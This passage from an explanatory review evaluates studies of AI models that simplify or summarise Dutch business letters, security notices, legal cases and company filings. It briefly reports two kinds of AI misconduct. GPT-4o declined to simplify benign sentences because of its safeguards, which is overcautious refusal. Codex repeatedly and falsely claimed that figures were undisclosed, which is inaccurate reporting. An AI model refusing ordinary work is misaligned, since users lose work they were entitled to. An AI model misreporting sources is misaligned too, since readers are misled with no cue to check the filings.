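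Ann also dropped the condition that the illness must come from the pregnancy. UWV pays sickness benefit for pregnancy-related illness, while most other illness outside the leave falls under the employer's own sick-leave policy. An employer whose employee breaks a leg in the fifth month could conclude from Ann's letter that UWV might pay. Her sentence is just about defensible because she wrote "may". Oddly, the researchers criticise ChatGPT for losing the link between the benefit and pregnancy-related symptoms, but ChatGPT's sentence mentions those symptoms and Ann's doesn't.

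Ann's most interesting change is adding the word "we." The original uses a passive sentence to explain that the timing of the illness determines which benefit the employee gets. Ann's active version says "we determine what benefit she is entitled to." The letter comes from Keerpunt, so an employer will take "we" to mean Keerpunt, which doesn't decide this. Guides to plain language recommend the active voice for good reason, but an active sentence needs a subject, and when the source doesn't provide one, the writer has to know who it is or guess. A model that follows the same advice faces the same problem, and the eight-step prompt listed the passive voice as something to watch for.

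Finally, Ann explained that the 16 weeks consist of six before the birth and ten after, and that a late baby makes the leave longer. The researchers call the second point a useful nuance, and it is correct. But the fixed split is too simple, since the employee can start leave as late as four weeks before the due date.

Ann's letter is still clearly better than the one from the open prompt. An employer who followed hers would apply at the right time, report the right things and plan for the right amount of leave. But if the same strict reading finds several changes in a text that the researchers considered clean, then "free from errors" is a looser standard than it sounds, and we can't assume it is any stricter when they apply it to ChatGPT's B1 version.

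### Readability

Janssen and colleagues measured readability with LiNT, a tool from Utrecht University that analyses Dutch text, and compared 13 features across all four letters. The table gives the averages for some of these features. Lower figures mean easier text in the first four rows, and higher figures mean more personal text in the last two.

| Feature | Originals | Editors | Open prompt | B1 prompt | Eight-step prompt |
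| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown words | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Clause length | 9.88 | 8.49 | 10.40 | 7.23 | 8.18 |
| Sentence length | 12.40 | 10.83 | 13.50 | 11.45 | 12.35 |
| Adjectival clauses | 1.34 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| References to people | 130.75 | 160.50 | 114.75 | 162.00 | 146.50 |
| Personal pronouns | 106.00 | 135.16 | 96.00 | 142.25 | 130.00 |

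The open prompt did not make the letters easier to read, and it introduced new errors. Its versions did slightly worse than the originals on every feature in the table, but four letters are too few to show that the prompt made them harder to read.

The B1 prompt produced the most familiar words and the shortest clauses, while the editors wrote the shortest sentences. The letters from all three ChatGPT conditions contained about three times as many enumerations as the originals and the editors' versions. Janssen and colleagues describe this increase as appropriate in the B1 version, although they list enumerations among the features of difficult sentences when they describe LiNT.

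The researchers treated their 28 texts as independent, but these are seven versions of each of four letters, and a letter on a complicated subject will probably stay hard in every version. Comparing the versions of each letter with one another would have been a better test. The main result would probably still hold, because the type of version accounted for 54% of the variation in unknown words and 63% of the variation in clause length.

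*Validating LiNT readability formula on various text categories* (van Diermen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compared LiNT's predictions with how well secondary-school students filled in missing words in 15 texts. These were novel extracts, terms and conditions, and texts from LiNT's original study. LiNT ranked the genres correctly by difficulty, but its predictions for individual texts differed significantly from the students' results. It did best on terms and conditions, the category closest to business letters. It is therefore reasonable to use LiNT to compare groups of texts, as Janssen and colleagues did, but not to conclude from a score that readers will understand a particular letter. Like the Flesch-Kincaid formula, LiNT also can't detect a reversed deadline.

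### Why the B1 prompt may have done best

The six-word prompt worked better than the eight-step one. Janssen and colleagues explain that B1 is a specific, well-defined goal, which is to simplify the language and keep the meaning. An open request leaves room for the model to improve the style, the tone or even the content, and this is how faulty inferences arise. The eight-step prompt also included B1, but only after several other steps that could already have introduced errors.

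This fits the errors in the maternity letter. The congratulations look like an attempt to be friendly, which a request for B1 doesn't particularly encourage. The eight-step prompt also required the model to gather and rearrange the information, which gives it more chances to separate a rule from its conditions.

But the study doesn't test the explanation. The prompts differ in length, wording and number of tasks all at once, so no comparison isolates the effect of any one of these. The article also describes the open prompt in three ways, as a request to make the text "reader-friendly", to make it "reader-focused" and to "improve the text". These may be different translations of the same Dutch sentence, but the exact words matter when the argument is about how a prompt's wording affects the result.

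B1 is also less well defined than the researchers suggest. As van Diermen points out, the European language levels describe what a reader can do, not how difficult a text is, and tools that assign levels to texts can disagree widely. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT had seen many texts labelled B1 and learned to imitate them. That is also a guess, but one could test it by asking ChatGPT for short sentences and common words without mentioning B1.

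In a press article about the study, *Can artificial intelligence replace your company's editor?*, Petrova (2026) wrote that models can reliably improve business documents if users give them "highly specific instructions". The study doesn't support this, because the most detailed prompt did worse than the six-word one and the study didn't measure reliability.

### How much four letters can tell us

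Finding no errors in four letters is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the B1 prompt spoiled one letter in three, the chance of four clean letters in a row would still be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. If it spoiled every second letter, the chance would be 6%. With only one answer each, differences between prompts could also be due to chance, including the eight-step prompt's worse result. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that another run might have given other results.

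The way the researchers looked for errors is a bigger problem. They judged the texts themselves, and the article describes no independent raters or attempt to hide who or what had written each version. Without a blind check, which Peters and Chin-Yee included, it's easy to read a professional's addition as a nuance and a chatbot's as a mistake. The article also has no fixed list of error types and no error counts. It analyzes one letter in detail, from the prompt that did worst, and misses at least two errors in it. The 12 ChatGPT texts therefore probably contain more errors than the article suggests, and the same may be true of the editors' texts.

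The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the editors. They had limited time and couldn't ask the client questions, which they would do in practice. Hank said he would have asked Keerpunt, "Should you send this letter?" A phone call might have settled who receives the money and which hours the advice was about. The study didn't test editors working with ChatGPT. Janssen and colleagues say they are now studying whether starting from an AI draft saves editors time.

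Newer models may well avoid the reversed deadline. The article doesn't say which version of ChatGPT it tested, so repeating the experiment would not show exactly how much has changed. The nearest newer test in Dutch comes from the City of Amsterdam. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) had more than 30 models, up to GPT-5, simplify sentences, including many from a set of 1,311 that the city had used in its communications. They scored the results with SARI, which measures how closely the words a model adds, keeps and deletes match those in a human simplification.

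On a five-point scale, nearly all the models got a 4, including GPT-5 and much smaller ones. The only 5 went to GEITje 7B Ultra, a small Dutch model that got the lowest possible mark for factual knowledge. We can learn little about errors from these scores, because a single wrong word such as "uiterlijk" hardly affects a word-matching score, and a model given separate sentences can't mix up rules from different parts of a letter.

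Another result from Amsterdam suggests that newer models don't necessarily handle gaps in a source better. Samson and colleagues gave the models 530 Dutch prompts that they couldn't or shouldn't simply answer, for example because information was missing. GPT-5 acknowledged the problem in only 14% of cases, against 43% for the older GPT-4o, although GPT-5 was set to its lowest reasoning level. Answering questions is different from rewriting letters, but a model that doesn't point out missing information when answering a question may not do so either when a letter omits who gets the money.

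## Specialists rating machine versions of technical, regulatory and legal documents

Janssen and colleagues themselves judged the business letters and overlooked at least two errors. A panel of specialists should catch more, and it also gives a company a figure for comparing models. But that figure depends heavily on how the researchers combine a dozen opinions into one verdict.

### Forty notices about software flaws

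Vehomäki and Kaski drew 100 software-flaw notices at random from those published in 2025, removed log excerpts and other material that wasn't prose, and set 40 notices aside for people to rate. In April 2025, they had GPT-4o simplify these 40 one sentence at a time, because many standard automatic measures work on single sentences.

Twelve people with some expertise in computer security read the originals and the new versions. They judged two statements about each new version, that it was easier to understand and that it kept the original's meaning, and could agree, disagree or do neither. A new version passed if more than 80% of the responses to each statement were "agree" and none were "disagree". Five of the 40 new versions passed.

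The rule is very strict, so the 35 texts that failed it were not necessarily wrong. If all twelve people rated a notice, at least ten had to agree with each statement and none could disagree. A version that eleven people found clear and accurate would fail if the twelfth thought it was no easier than the original.

Each notice therefore received 24 votes, and one disagreement was enough to fail it. If one vote in twelve was a disagreement and these fell at random, a notice would have a (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%, chance of receiving none. About five notices in 40 would then pass, which is what happened. Real disagreements surely cluster on the worse texts, so one in twelve isn't an estimate of the actual share. But the calculation shows that a small share of disagreements, spread widely, would be enough to produce the result.

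The other 35 weren't necessarily fine either. Vehomäki and Kaski don't publish the votes for each notice, so readers can't tell a text that one fussy rater rejected from one that everybody rejected. They report that preserving the meaning was the biggest difficulty and the point on which the raters disagreed most. The rule suits their purpose, which was to build a set of good simplifications for testing other systems, because throwing out some good texts does that little harm. But five out of 40 is close to useless as an estimate of how often GPT-4o spoils a notice.

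The procedure also put the model at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o saw each sentence without the rest of the notice, while the raters judged whole notices. Someone who pastes a full notice into a chatbot might get a better result.

### What GPT-4o did to the notices

Vehomäki and Kaski describe only one specific error, in which GPT-4o rounded a version number to 4.3. They found "at least one" such case and suggest telling the model to leave version numbers unchanged, but they didn't test whether that works.

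More generally, GPT-4o's versions contained fewer security terms, such as the names of tools and attack techniques. Vehomäki and Kaski used a program that recognises these terms and counted an average of 2.6 per notice in the originals and 1.65 in GPT-4o's versions. The reading grade also fell, from 12.45 to 9.49. The two changes are probably connected, because technical names tend to be long and the whole improvement in the grade came from shorter words. GPT-4o's sentences were slightly longer than the originals', averaging about 22 words compared with 21.

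An executive wouldn't need some of these names, but the count doesn't show which. It also doesn't distinguish names that GPT-4o explained in plain words from names it dropped.

For some sentences, GPT-4o returned no simplification. One described an attack that works only if the victim opens a malicious file. Vehomäki and Kaski suspect that the model's safeguards against harmful content were responsible. They put the original sentences back before the raters saw the texts, so some of the rated texts were partly unsimplified. They don't say how many.

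This fault could matter more to a company than the rounding. The sentence about the malicious file suggests an obvious precaution, warning the staff. Software that processes notices automatically and joins whatever output it receives would leave that sentence out, and the result would still read smoothly.

### Expert comments and a glossary

Vehomäki and Kaski tried two ways to improve the results. In July 2025, they gave GPT-4o the 35 notices that had failed, along with its first attempts and the raters' comments, and asked for better versions. Separately, they built a system around the small model Gemma 3 that looked up technical terms in security glossaries and wrote explanations of them before simplifying the notice.

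The table shows averages per notice. The last column is a software estimate of how similar two texts are in meaning, where 1 is the most similar.

| Version | Reading grade | Words | Security terms | Similarity to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 12.45 | 44 | 2.60 | |
| GPT-4o, first attempt | 9.49 | 55 | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, after expert comments | 10.74 | 60 | 2.23 | 0.92 |
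| Gemma 3 alone | 14.50 | 35 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 with glossary | 14.20 | 55 | 2.85 | 0.92 |

With the comments, GPT-4o restored more than half of the lost terms, but its text became slightly longer and harder to read. Two other similarity measures also rose. The comments may not explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4o also worked on whole notices this time and could see its earlier attempt.

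Ten specialists then rated the second versions and compared them with the first, but Vehomäki and Kaski don't report how the specialists voted. The only evidence that the comments helped is therefore the software's scores. A second vote under the same rule would have been the most useful number in the study.

The glossary raised Gemma's similarity score from 0.86 to 0.92, as high as GPT-4o's after the expert comments. But the output was almost two grades harder to read than the original, with words just as long and sentences about five words longer, so the system kept the meaning largely by not simplifying. Some of the gain over plain Gemma may also have come from cutting less, since plain Gemma reduced most notices to a single sentence. No human rated either Gemma version. Explaining a term might help a reader even if it makes the sentence longer, and the grade level doesn't measure that,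 so the glossary may have helped more than the table suggests.

### The Australian regulator's trial

Two organisations ran blind comparisons in early 2024, using models that are now several generations old. Both asked for summaries, which omit content by design, so the results are less relevant to simplification than those of the study of software flaws. The comparisons are still worth knowing about because people often cite them and they show what specialists notice.

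The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, had Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, run a trial from 15 January to 16 February 2024. Meta's model Llama 2 70B summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, and ten ASIC staff did the same task, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

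Five other ASIC employees then scored the summaries without being told that a machine had written some of them. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), the staff-written summaries got 61 of 75 points (81%) and Llama 2's got 35 (47%). Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected it was an AI trial.

Wright (2024), in *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, gives the scores on three of the five criteria, each worth 15 points. Subtracting them from the totals gives the other two combined:

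| Criterion | Staff | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence and consistency | 12 | 10 |
| Finding mentions of ASIC | 15 | 5 |
| Finding recommendations on conflicts of interest | 8 | 5 |
| Length, and finding references to more regulation | 26 | 15 |

The model's summaries were almost as coherent as the staff's. The model was much worse at finding things in long documents, and its poor score for mentions of ASIC accounts for 10 of the 26 points between it and the staff. Someone judging the summaries by how well they read would have missed most of this.

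interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at summarising* quotes assessors' comments that include clear cases of each kind of error. The model missed a passage about ASIC under the heading "corporate regulator", perhaps because the heading didn't use the name. It listed recommendations from an attachment as the submission's own. It presented legal professional privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, as a conflict of interest. When one submission didn't mention ASIC, the staff member said so, but the model supplied analysis that wasn't in the document.

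ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee in May that the summaries were bland but not misleading. AWS's draft report, published later, stated that some of them contained misleading information. A reader can notice blandness, but not misleading information, without opening the source.

The trial doesn't show that models in general are bad at summarising. ASIC acknowledged that the team spent only one week tuning the model and its instructions, and AWS noted that promising new models came out during the trial. The staff who wrote summaries also worked for the same organisation as the assessors and probably shared their sense of what a useful summary contains, which would have helped the staff. The staff still got only 8 of 15 points for finding the recommendations.

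The interest.co.nz journalist had the newer Llama 3.1 summarise the article about the trial. The summary got most things right but wrongly called Llama 2 an Amazon model, a mistake that only readers who already knew who makes Llama would be likely to catch.

### The Ashurst trial

The law firm Ashurst ran trials of AI tools with 411 staff from November 2023 to March 2024. In a blind study that was part of the trials, four of its expert lawyers scored summaries of four UK court cases, some written by the firm's lawyers and some by AI tools. Ashurst wouldn't name the tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*.

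Ashurst reports in *Vox PopulAI* that the experts gave the machine summaries an average of 3 out of 5 for accuracy and the lawyers' summaries 3.5. The machine's score matched or beat the human one in 67% of cases. But the machine scores ranged from 1 to 4, while the lawyers' ranged from 3 to 4. One machine summary gave the wrong verdict, and the expert who read it stopped taking the rest of it seriously and gave it 1 out of 5 on every criterion.

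A summary with the wrong verdict is worse than no summary, yet it may lower an average rating by only a fraction of a point. The rule in the study of software flaws has the opposite fault, because a text fails if it draws a single objection of any kind. A company can't learn from either method how often readers will be seriously misled. To find that out, assessors have to record what was wrong and how much it matters, as ASIC's assessors did, at least in their comments.

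The percentages also come from very few texts, probably no more than about a dozen machine summaries, since there were only four cases and a handful of tools. Each expert read a different case, so a low score could result from a bad summary, a hard case or a strict expert. Ashurst acknowledges this. One expert objected to inconsistent grammar, another cared about completeness, and a third looked at whether the vocabulary was archaic.

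Specialists can also misjudge what is an error. In another part of the trials, a participant refused to believe a correct point that an AI tool made about a court judgment because it was so unusual.

The study was only partly blind in practice. The experts correctly identified every human-written summary, but they mistook half of the machine summaries for human work or couldn't decide. An expert who recognises a colleague's writing may rate it more generously. *Vox PopulAI* is also the firm's own publication, aimed partly at clients, although it reports the hallucinations openly.

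### Newer panels

Nobody seems to have repeated either trial with a newer model. The closest test of legal summaries, the *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), found the opposite. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, gave 20 documents to four legal AI tools and to independent lawyers, who didn't know they were in a study. Large law firms supplied the documents and a list of 197 facts that the summaries should contain.

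The lawyers' summaries contained 50.3% of the expected facts, and the tools' contained between 58.9% and 77.2%. This is decent evidence that the tools omitted less than the lawyers did. It doesn't show that the tools were more accurate, because a summary that included every expected fact and added a false one would get full marks. Longer answers tended to score higher, and the lawyers wrote the shortest ones. A language model did the scoring, at least one of the vendors is a Vals AI customer, and vendors could withdraw their products before publication, as LexisNexis did.

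Even so, one example shows why a list of facts is useful. The task was to summarise new US rules on reporting suspicious transactions in one paragraph. One response covered who must report, to whom and within how many days, but not that the duty starts at $5,000. An ordinary reader would have no reason to think anything was missing.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a larger comparison of general text, favours human writers. Crowd workers blindly rated summaries of documents from five sets, one of them EU legislation. For each document, three people compared one human summary with five by models. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, and the lead grew when the researchers used newly written human summaries that the models couldn't have seen in training. The researchers argue that earlier studies found models competitive because raters gave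 only an overall preference. The raters in this study weren't specialists, so they may have missed errors that a lawyer would catch.

The two results don't really conflict, because Vals AI compared the tools with busy lawyers who wrote as little as they could, and it checked only for omissions. A company should probably consider which study's writers are more like its own staff on an ordinary day.

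In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), a study of medical text, specialists rated summaries written by ten experienced specialists and three models. The human summaries did slightly better. Claude Sonnet came close, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored significantly lower in three categories. Raters identified the human summary 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. One rater recognised the expert's summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave the range of doses, which the expert had left out.

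*Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025) had two finance experts compare human-written summaries of financial data with 20 by GPT-4o and 20 by a locally run model. The experts found the models' wording professional and suitable for the job, but said their summaries lacked the figures a reader needs to judge how much something has changed. Both thought the models' summaries would do as first drafts. The study is one of the few tests on ordinary business reporting, but it rests on two people's opinions.

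Specialists can also help define the errors to look for, instead of only giving scores. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) used both approaches on simplified Vietnamese law. Grok-1 did well on readability and consistency but lost some of the legal detail. Claude 3 Opus scored high on accuracy, but an analysis of 60 complex articles, using a list of error types that experts had validated, found many subtle and serious errors of legal reasoning in its output. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The finding that high accuracy scores can accompany serious errors probably still holds, since a text can be right almost everywhere and wrong about the one condition that decides a case.

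Beauchemin and colleagues combined the two approaches for their Quebec insurance texts. Their annotators first placed each simplification in one of three broad bands, because earlier research had found that legal experts naturally think in three regions rather than ten steps. The annotators then looked for specific legal errors. This order may matter, because someone who has already put a text in the top band has a reason not to find much wrong with it.

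### The Gemini study of business use

Mboli, Marko and Yemson (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Ready for Business Integration?*, report that Google's Bard (now Gemini) simplified text with 75% success and 25% errors. These figures shouldn't be used to measure how often the meaning changed.

The researchers' program sent Bard reviews by visitors to Disneyland, each with the single word "Simplify". It processed 3,324 of about 42,600 reviews before the errors became constant. Of the responses, 827 were technical failures that returned a string of code, and four were refusals. The other 2,493 counted as successes, apparently because they contained a rewritten review.

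No human checked whether the simplifications counted as successes kept the meaning. Mboli and colleagues used a similarity score instead. To test the score, they compared each review with itself, which always gives 1, and then with its simplified version. The two sets of scores differed significantly, and they concluded that the measure was 99.99% accurate. The test can show only that the simplified reviews weren't identical to the originals.

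Their own example of a correct response includes an unrequested placeholder for a picture of Christmas decorations. It also changes "took the kids" to "I took my kids", although the reviewer could have been a grandparent.

### What a specialist can't judge

The people who can check a simplified text for accuracy are usually not its intended readers. Vehomäki and Kaski write of their own study that security professionals find it hard to tell how understandable a text is to someone without their background, while a layperson can't reliably tell whether the meaning has been preserved. So the raters who judged whether a text was "easier to understand than the original" had already understood the original.

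Specialists' knowledge can make a panel too lenient, because they fill gaps without noticing. For example, a simplified security notice might read "Attackers could use this flaw to run their own code on the server." A security professional knows this means the attackers could take over the machine, and would agree that the sentence is accurate and easy to read. A finance director might not see why it matters that someone else's code is running, and might put off the repair until next year.

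Expertise can also make a panel too strict. A specialist may object that the notice no longer names the class of flaw, even though the finance director never needed that detail. Because panels can err in either direction, the share of texts they reject may be higher or lower than the share that would mislead the intended reader.

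## Condensed company reports tested against share prices and official filings

Investors now read many company filings through AI tools. AlphaSense, for example, answers questions about filings and has customers such as JP Morgan and Pfizer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*. Condensed company reports can be checked without relying on a panel's opinion, by comparing them with the share price reaction to a company's results or with the correct figures in its official filings. Researchers have applied these checks to summaries and to memos that models write from filings. Neither is simplification, so the error rates below don't carry over directly to a plain-language letter.

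### A withdrawn study of summaries and share prices

In the best-known of these studies, *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company reports explained share-price movements better than the reports themselves did. The study no longer counts as evidence, because they withdrew it on 9 October 2025 after one of them tried and failed to replicate its key results. They did not say in their notice what went wrong. The design is still worth understanding because the claim spread widely, and the reasoning behind it would be doubtful even if the results had been replicated.

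The study used management discussions and earnings call transcripts from US companies outside the financial sector, for 2009 to 2020. The management discussion is the part of an annual report in which managers explain the year's results. On an earnings call, managers present results and answer analysts' questions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, summarised 1,790 discussions and 8,537 transcripts. The model was instructed to use only information in the text, with no limit on length.

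To measure the tone of each original and each summary, Kim and colleagues counted positive and negative words from a financial dictionary:

Tone = (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)

A report with 60 positive and 40 negative words has a tone of 0.2. If its summary keeps 15 of the positive words and 5 of the negative ones, the summary's tone is 0.5. The researchers tested how well each score explained the company's share return over two trading days, after subtracting the overall market's movement and controlling for factors such as company size and how far earnings had differed from forecasts. For earnings calls, they reported that their model explained 7.3% of the variation in returns using the originals' tone and 14.1% using the summaries'.

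They also reported that summarising pushed tone towards the extremes. Calls that were more positive than the median became slightly more positive (the average rose from 0.398 to 0.424), and the rest became slightly less positive (the average fell from 0.092 to 0.082). Management discussions showed the same pattern.

Their measure of "bloat" was the share of a document that the summary did without:

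Bloat = (n − n*) ÷ n

Here n is the number of words in the original. In theory, n* is the length at which another word would cost an investor more attention than it is worth. In practice, it was the length of whatever GPT-3.5 returned. The average management discussion had 17,901 words and the average summary 3,779, which gives (17,901 − 3,779) ÷ 17,901, or 0.79. (The average they reported, 0.75, is a little lower because they calculated bloat for each document first.)

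Bloat therefore counts every word the model deleted as waste. If a summary cuts a 10,000-word report to 2,500 words, the bloat is 0.75, whether the deleted words are all standard phrases or include the only paragraph about a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise Disney's calls 50 times each and got nearly the same bloat every time, but this doesn't show that the deleted text was unimportant, because the model could delete the same important paragraph each time.

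Other publications reported the claim without this caveat. Chicago Booth Review's *The Equation* (2023) reported that the disclosures were bloated by about 70%. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) repeated the result and concluded that the most advanced models can now write reliable summaries. Both came out before the withdrawal, so they still present the claim as a finding.

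### Why a market test can't show that a summary is faithful

If summaries do make good reports sound better and bad ones worse, this may be because the model removed noise, as Kim and colleagues concluded. Managers with bad news tend to write longer and more complicated reports, and a summary without the padding would show the bad news more clearly. In support, they reported that sentences with standard phrases made up 5.45% of the words in the management discussions and only 2.66% in the summaries.

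The model may instead have exaggerated. A report on a good year usually contains some reservations, and a summary that drops them will sound more positive. This is plausible because models tend to make scientific findings sound more certain and more general than the source does. The tone score doesn't show which happened. In the example above, it would be the same whether the 35 missing negative words repeated one complaint or belonged to several separate warnings.

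Share prices don't establish whether a summary preserves a report's meaning, because they reflect how investors interpreted the news over two days. If a company announces record profits and mentions that its largest customer may leave next year, investors might overlook the warning and push the price up. A summary that omits the warning would then match the price rise better than a faithful one. Comparing a summary's tone with the price change can also miss factual errors, since attributing the profits to the wrong division doesn't change the tone.

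Share prices still have some use as a yardstick. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found a strong association between the tone a model extracts from unaltered earnings-call transcripts and share returns on the day of the call, so tone evidently contains information that investors care about. But a summary can help someone predict prices without preserving the report's meaning.

### Summaries that change the investment view

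A more direct test is whether a reader draws the same conclusion from the summary as from the source. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 earnings-call transcripts. All were from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4 mini condensed each text to a fixed number of bullet points, a little over 4% of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged from the original or the summary whether the outlook for the shares was bad, neutral or good.

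The verdict changed for 31.5% of the management discussions and 24.9% of the calls when the model read a summary instead of the original. Some of this is chance, because a model can give different answers to the same text. But rereading the original changed the verdict for only 7.0% of the discussions and 5.7% of the calls, so summarising accounts for most of the changes.

To find the cause, Lee and colleagues had a model split the texts into single facts and sort them into headline facts, context and boilerplate. In an invented example, "Sales rose 12%" is a headline fact, and "mainly because one customer ordered early" is context. Context made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% in their summaries. A summary can therefore mislead even when every sentence is accurate, because it leaves out reservations and comparisons that put the main figures into perspective.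 The calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

To test whether the missing context mattered, the researchers put omitted facts back into the summaries that had changed the verdict. Restoring context brought back the original verdict for 37% of the management discussions, compared with 16% to 19% when they restored the same number of boilerplate or random facts. For calls, restoring context did so in 33% of cases, compared with 19% to 27% for the other facts. Lost context explains part of the problem, but most of the changed verdicts stayed changed. Asking the model from the start to keep caveats and comparisons lowered the rate of changed verdicts for management discussions from 31.5% to 21.2%, still three times the rate for rereading.

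Some models' summaries made companies look worse, and others made them look better. When two models summarised the same document, the verdicts differed about a quarter of the time. An investor therefore can't correct for the bias without knowing which model wrote the summary. Two models' summaries of a Lockheed Martin call differed in how they handled two statements by managers. The managers said the opportunity from Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also warned that the charges already taken on older programmes did not guarantee an end to the problems.

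The study's main weakness is that it used language models in place of human investors. Human analysts might notice that a summary lacks context and look it up, or might know the company well enough not to need it. The verdict based on the original text serves as the reference, but it isn't necessarily right. Cutting a text to 4% of its length is also far more drastic than simplifying it. But in a smaller test that allowed up to 40 bullet points, verdicts still changed much more often than when the models reread the same text.

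Lee and colleagues also ran a market test with a commercial product that forecasts the next quarter's share returns. They published only relative changes in accuracy, which they measured as the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of shares. Their figures imply that forecasts from ordinary summaries were about an eighth less accurate than forecasts from the originals. The withdrawn paper claimed the opposite, although its claim was about the immediate price reaction.

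They then tried a more careful procedure, in which a model compares several candidate summaries with the source and picks the one the source best supports. Forecasts from these summaries were 8.3% more accurate than forecasts from the originals. That improvement would help an investor, but it again shows that forecast accuracy doesn't measure fidelity, because a perfectly faithful summary should lead to the same forecast as its source.

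*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment in which investors received an AI-generated summary of the annual report during companies' virtual conference calls. These companies received 46% more questions than others, more of them from less experienced investors, and the questions stayed closer to the summary's topics. The summaries seem to have encouraged people to take part. They may also have influenced what people asked about, in which case investors would ask fewer questions about a risk that the summary left out.

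Ko, Gao and Leung (2026), in *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?*, report that after AI-generated summaries of earnings calls became available, analysts' forecasts grew less accurate and differed more from one another, especially for large companies. The findings are preliminary, and mistakes in the summaries are only one possible cause. Analysts might also do worse because they read a summary instead of the transcript, even if the summary is accurate.

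### From errors per claim to errors per document

Official filings allow a stricter check, because a figure either matches them or doesn't. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos about 30 large US companies over 12 quarters, from 2023 to 2025. Each memo had 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures.

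For each memo, the system received a bundle with the quarterly or annual report, the earnings release and sometimes presentations and transcripts, and had to use only those documents. The researchers estimate that each system received 105.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its 360 memos, or about 290,000 per memo, and wrote about 1,300 per memo. Finding and choosing material in several long documents gives a system many more chances to make mistakes than rewriting one letter does.

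Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same bundle of filings. A claim counted as refuted only if the filings directly contradicted it for the same company, period and measure. Depending on the system, 1.17% to 1.77% of claims were refuted, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim.

Most of the gap is simple arithmetic. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, it is right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, a memo with n claims is free of errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is:

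1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 63.2 claims per memo, and 1.77% of them were wrong. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong claim in a memo would be 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 68%. The table compares this calculation for each system with what Luo and colleagues found.

| System | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Memos with an error, if independent | Memos with an error, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
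| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% | 1.5 |

For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the observed figures are only slightly below the calculated ones, so their errors were spread almost randomly across memos. Codex's errors clustered strongly, with at least 37% of them in the 25 of its 360 memos (7%) that had six or more refuted claims.

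One reason for the clustering is that a memo can repeat the same mistake. In a Codex memo about Home Depot, the software refuted seven of 47 claims. Three of these repeated the false statement that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth (growth excluding newly opened stores), which the earnings release gives as 0.8%. Two others repeated one wrong figure for sales per square foot. Codex falsely stated that information was not disclosed 132 times, a third of all its refuted claims, while the other three systems together did so twice. Such a statement is worse than an ordinary omission because a reader who believes it has no reason to look for the information.

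The error rates depend on which claims are counted. According to an appendix to the paper, opinions and disclaimers, such as "the outlook is constructive", don't count towards the error rate, but the published rates include them in the total number of claims. Leaving them out raises the rates to between 1.3% and 2.2%. It hardly changes the share of memos that the formula predicts will contain an error, because each memo then has fewer claims. Of the claims that the software either fully confirmed or refuted, 2.5% to 3.6% were wrong.

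The software fully confirmed fewer than half of the claims. People checked 200 of the claims it refuted and agreed with it on 94%, so correcting for false alarms should lower the share of affected memos by only a few percentage points. Counting errors that the software missed could raise the share by more. Luo and colleagues describe a similar check of claims that the software had confirmed, but they left the results blank in the paper.

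The Home Depot memo's section on the latest quarter gives total sales of $39.7 billion and building materials sales of $52.8 billion. The second figure is presumably for the full year, since a company can't sell more of one kind of product than it sells altogether. A reader could have caught this error without the filings, but the software rated the claim "partially verified" because one of its two numbers matched them.

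A memo also counts as affected no matter how small the error is. Readers could ignore some of the refuted claims without harm, so the four memos in ten that are affected are not necessarily all dangerous. But readers have no sign of which memos and which claims to check.

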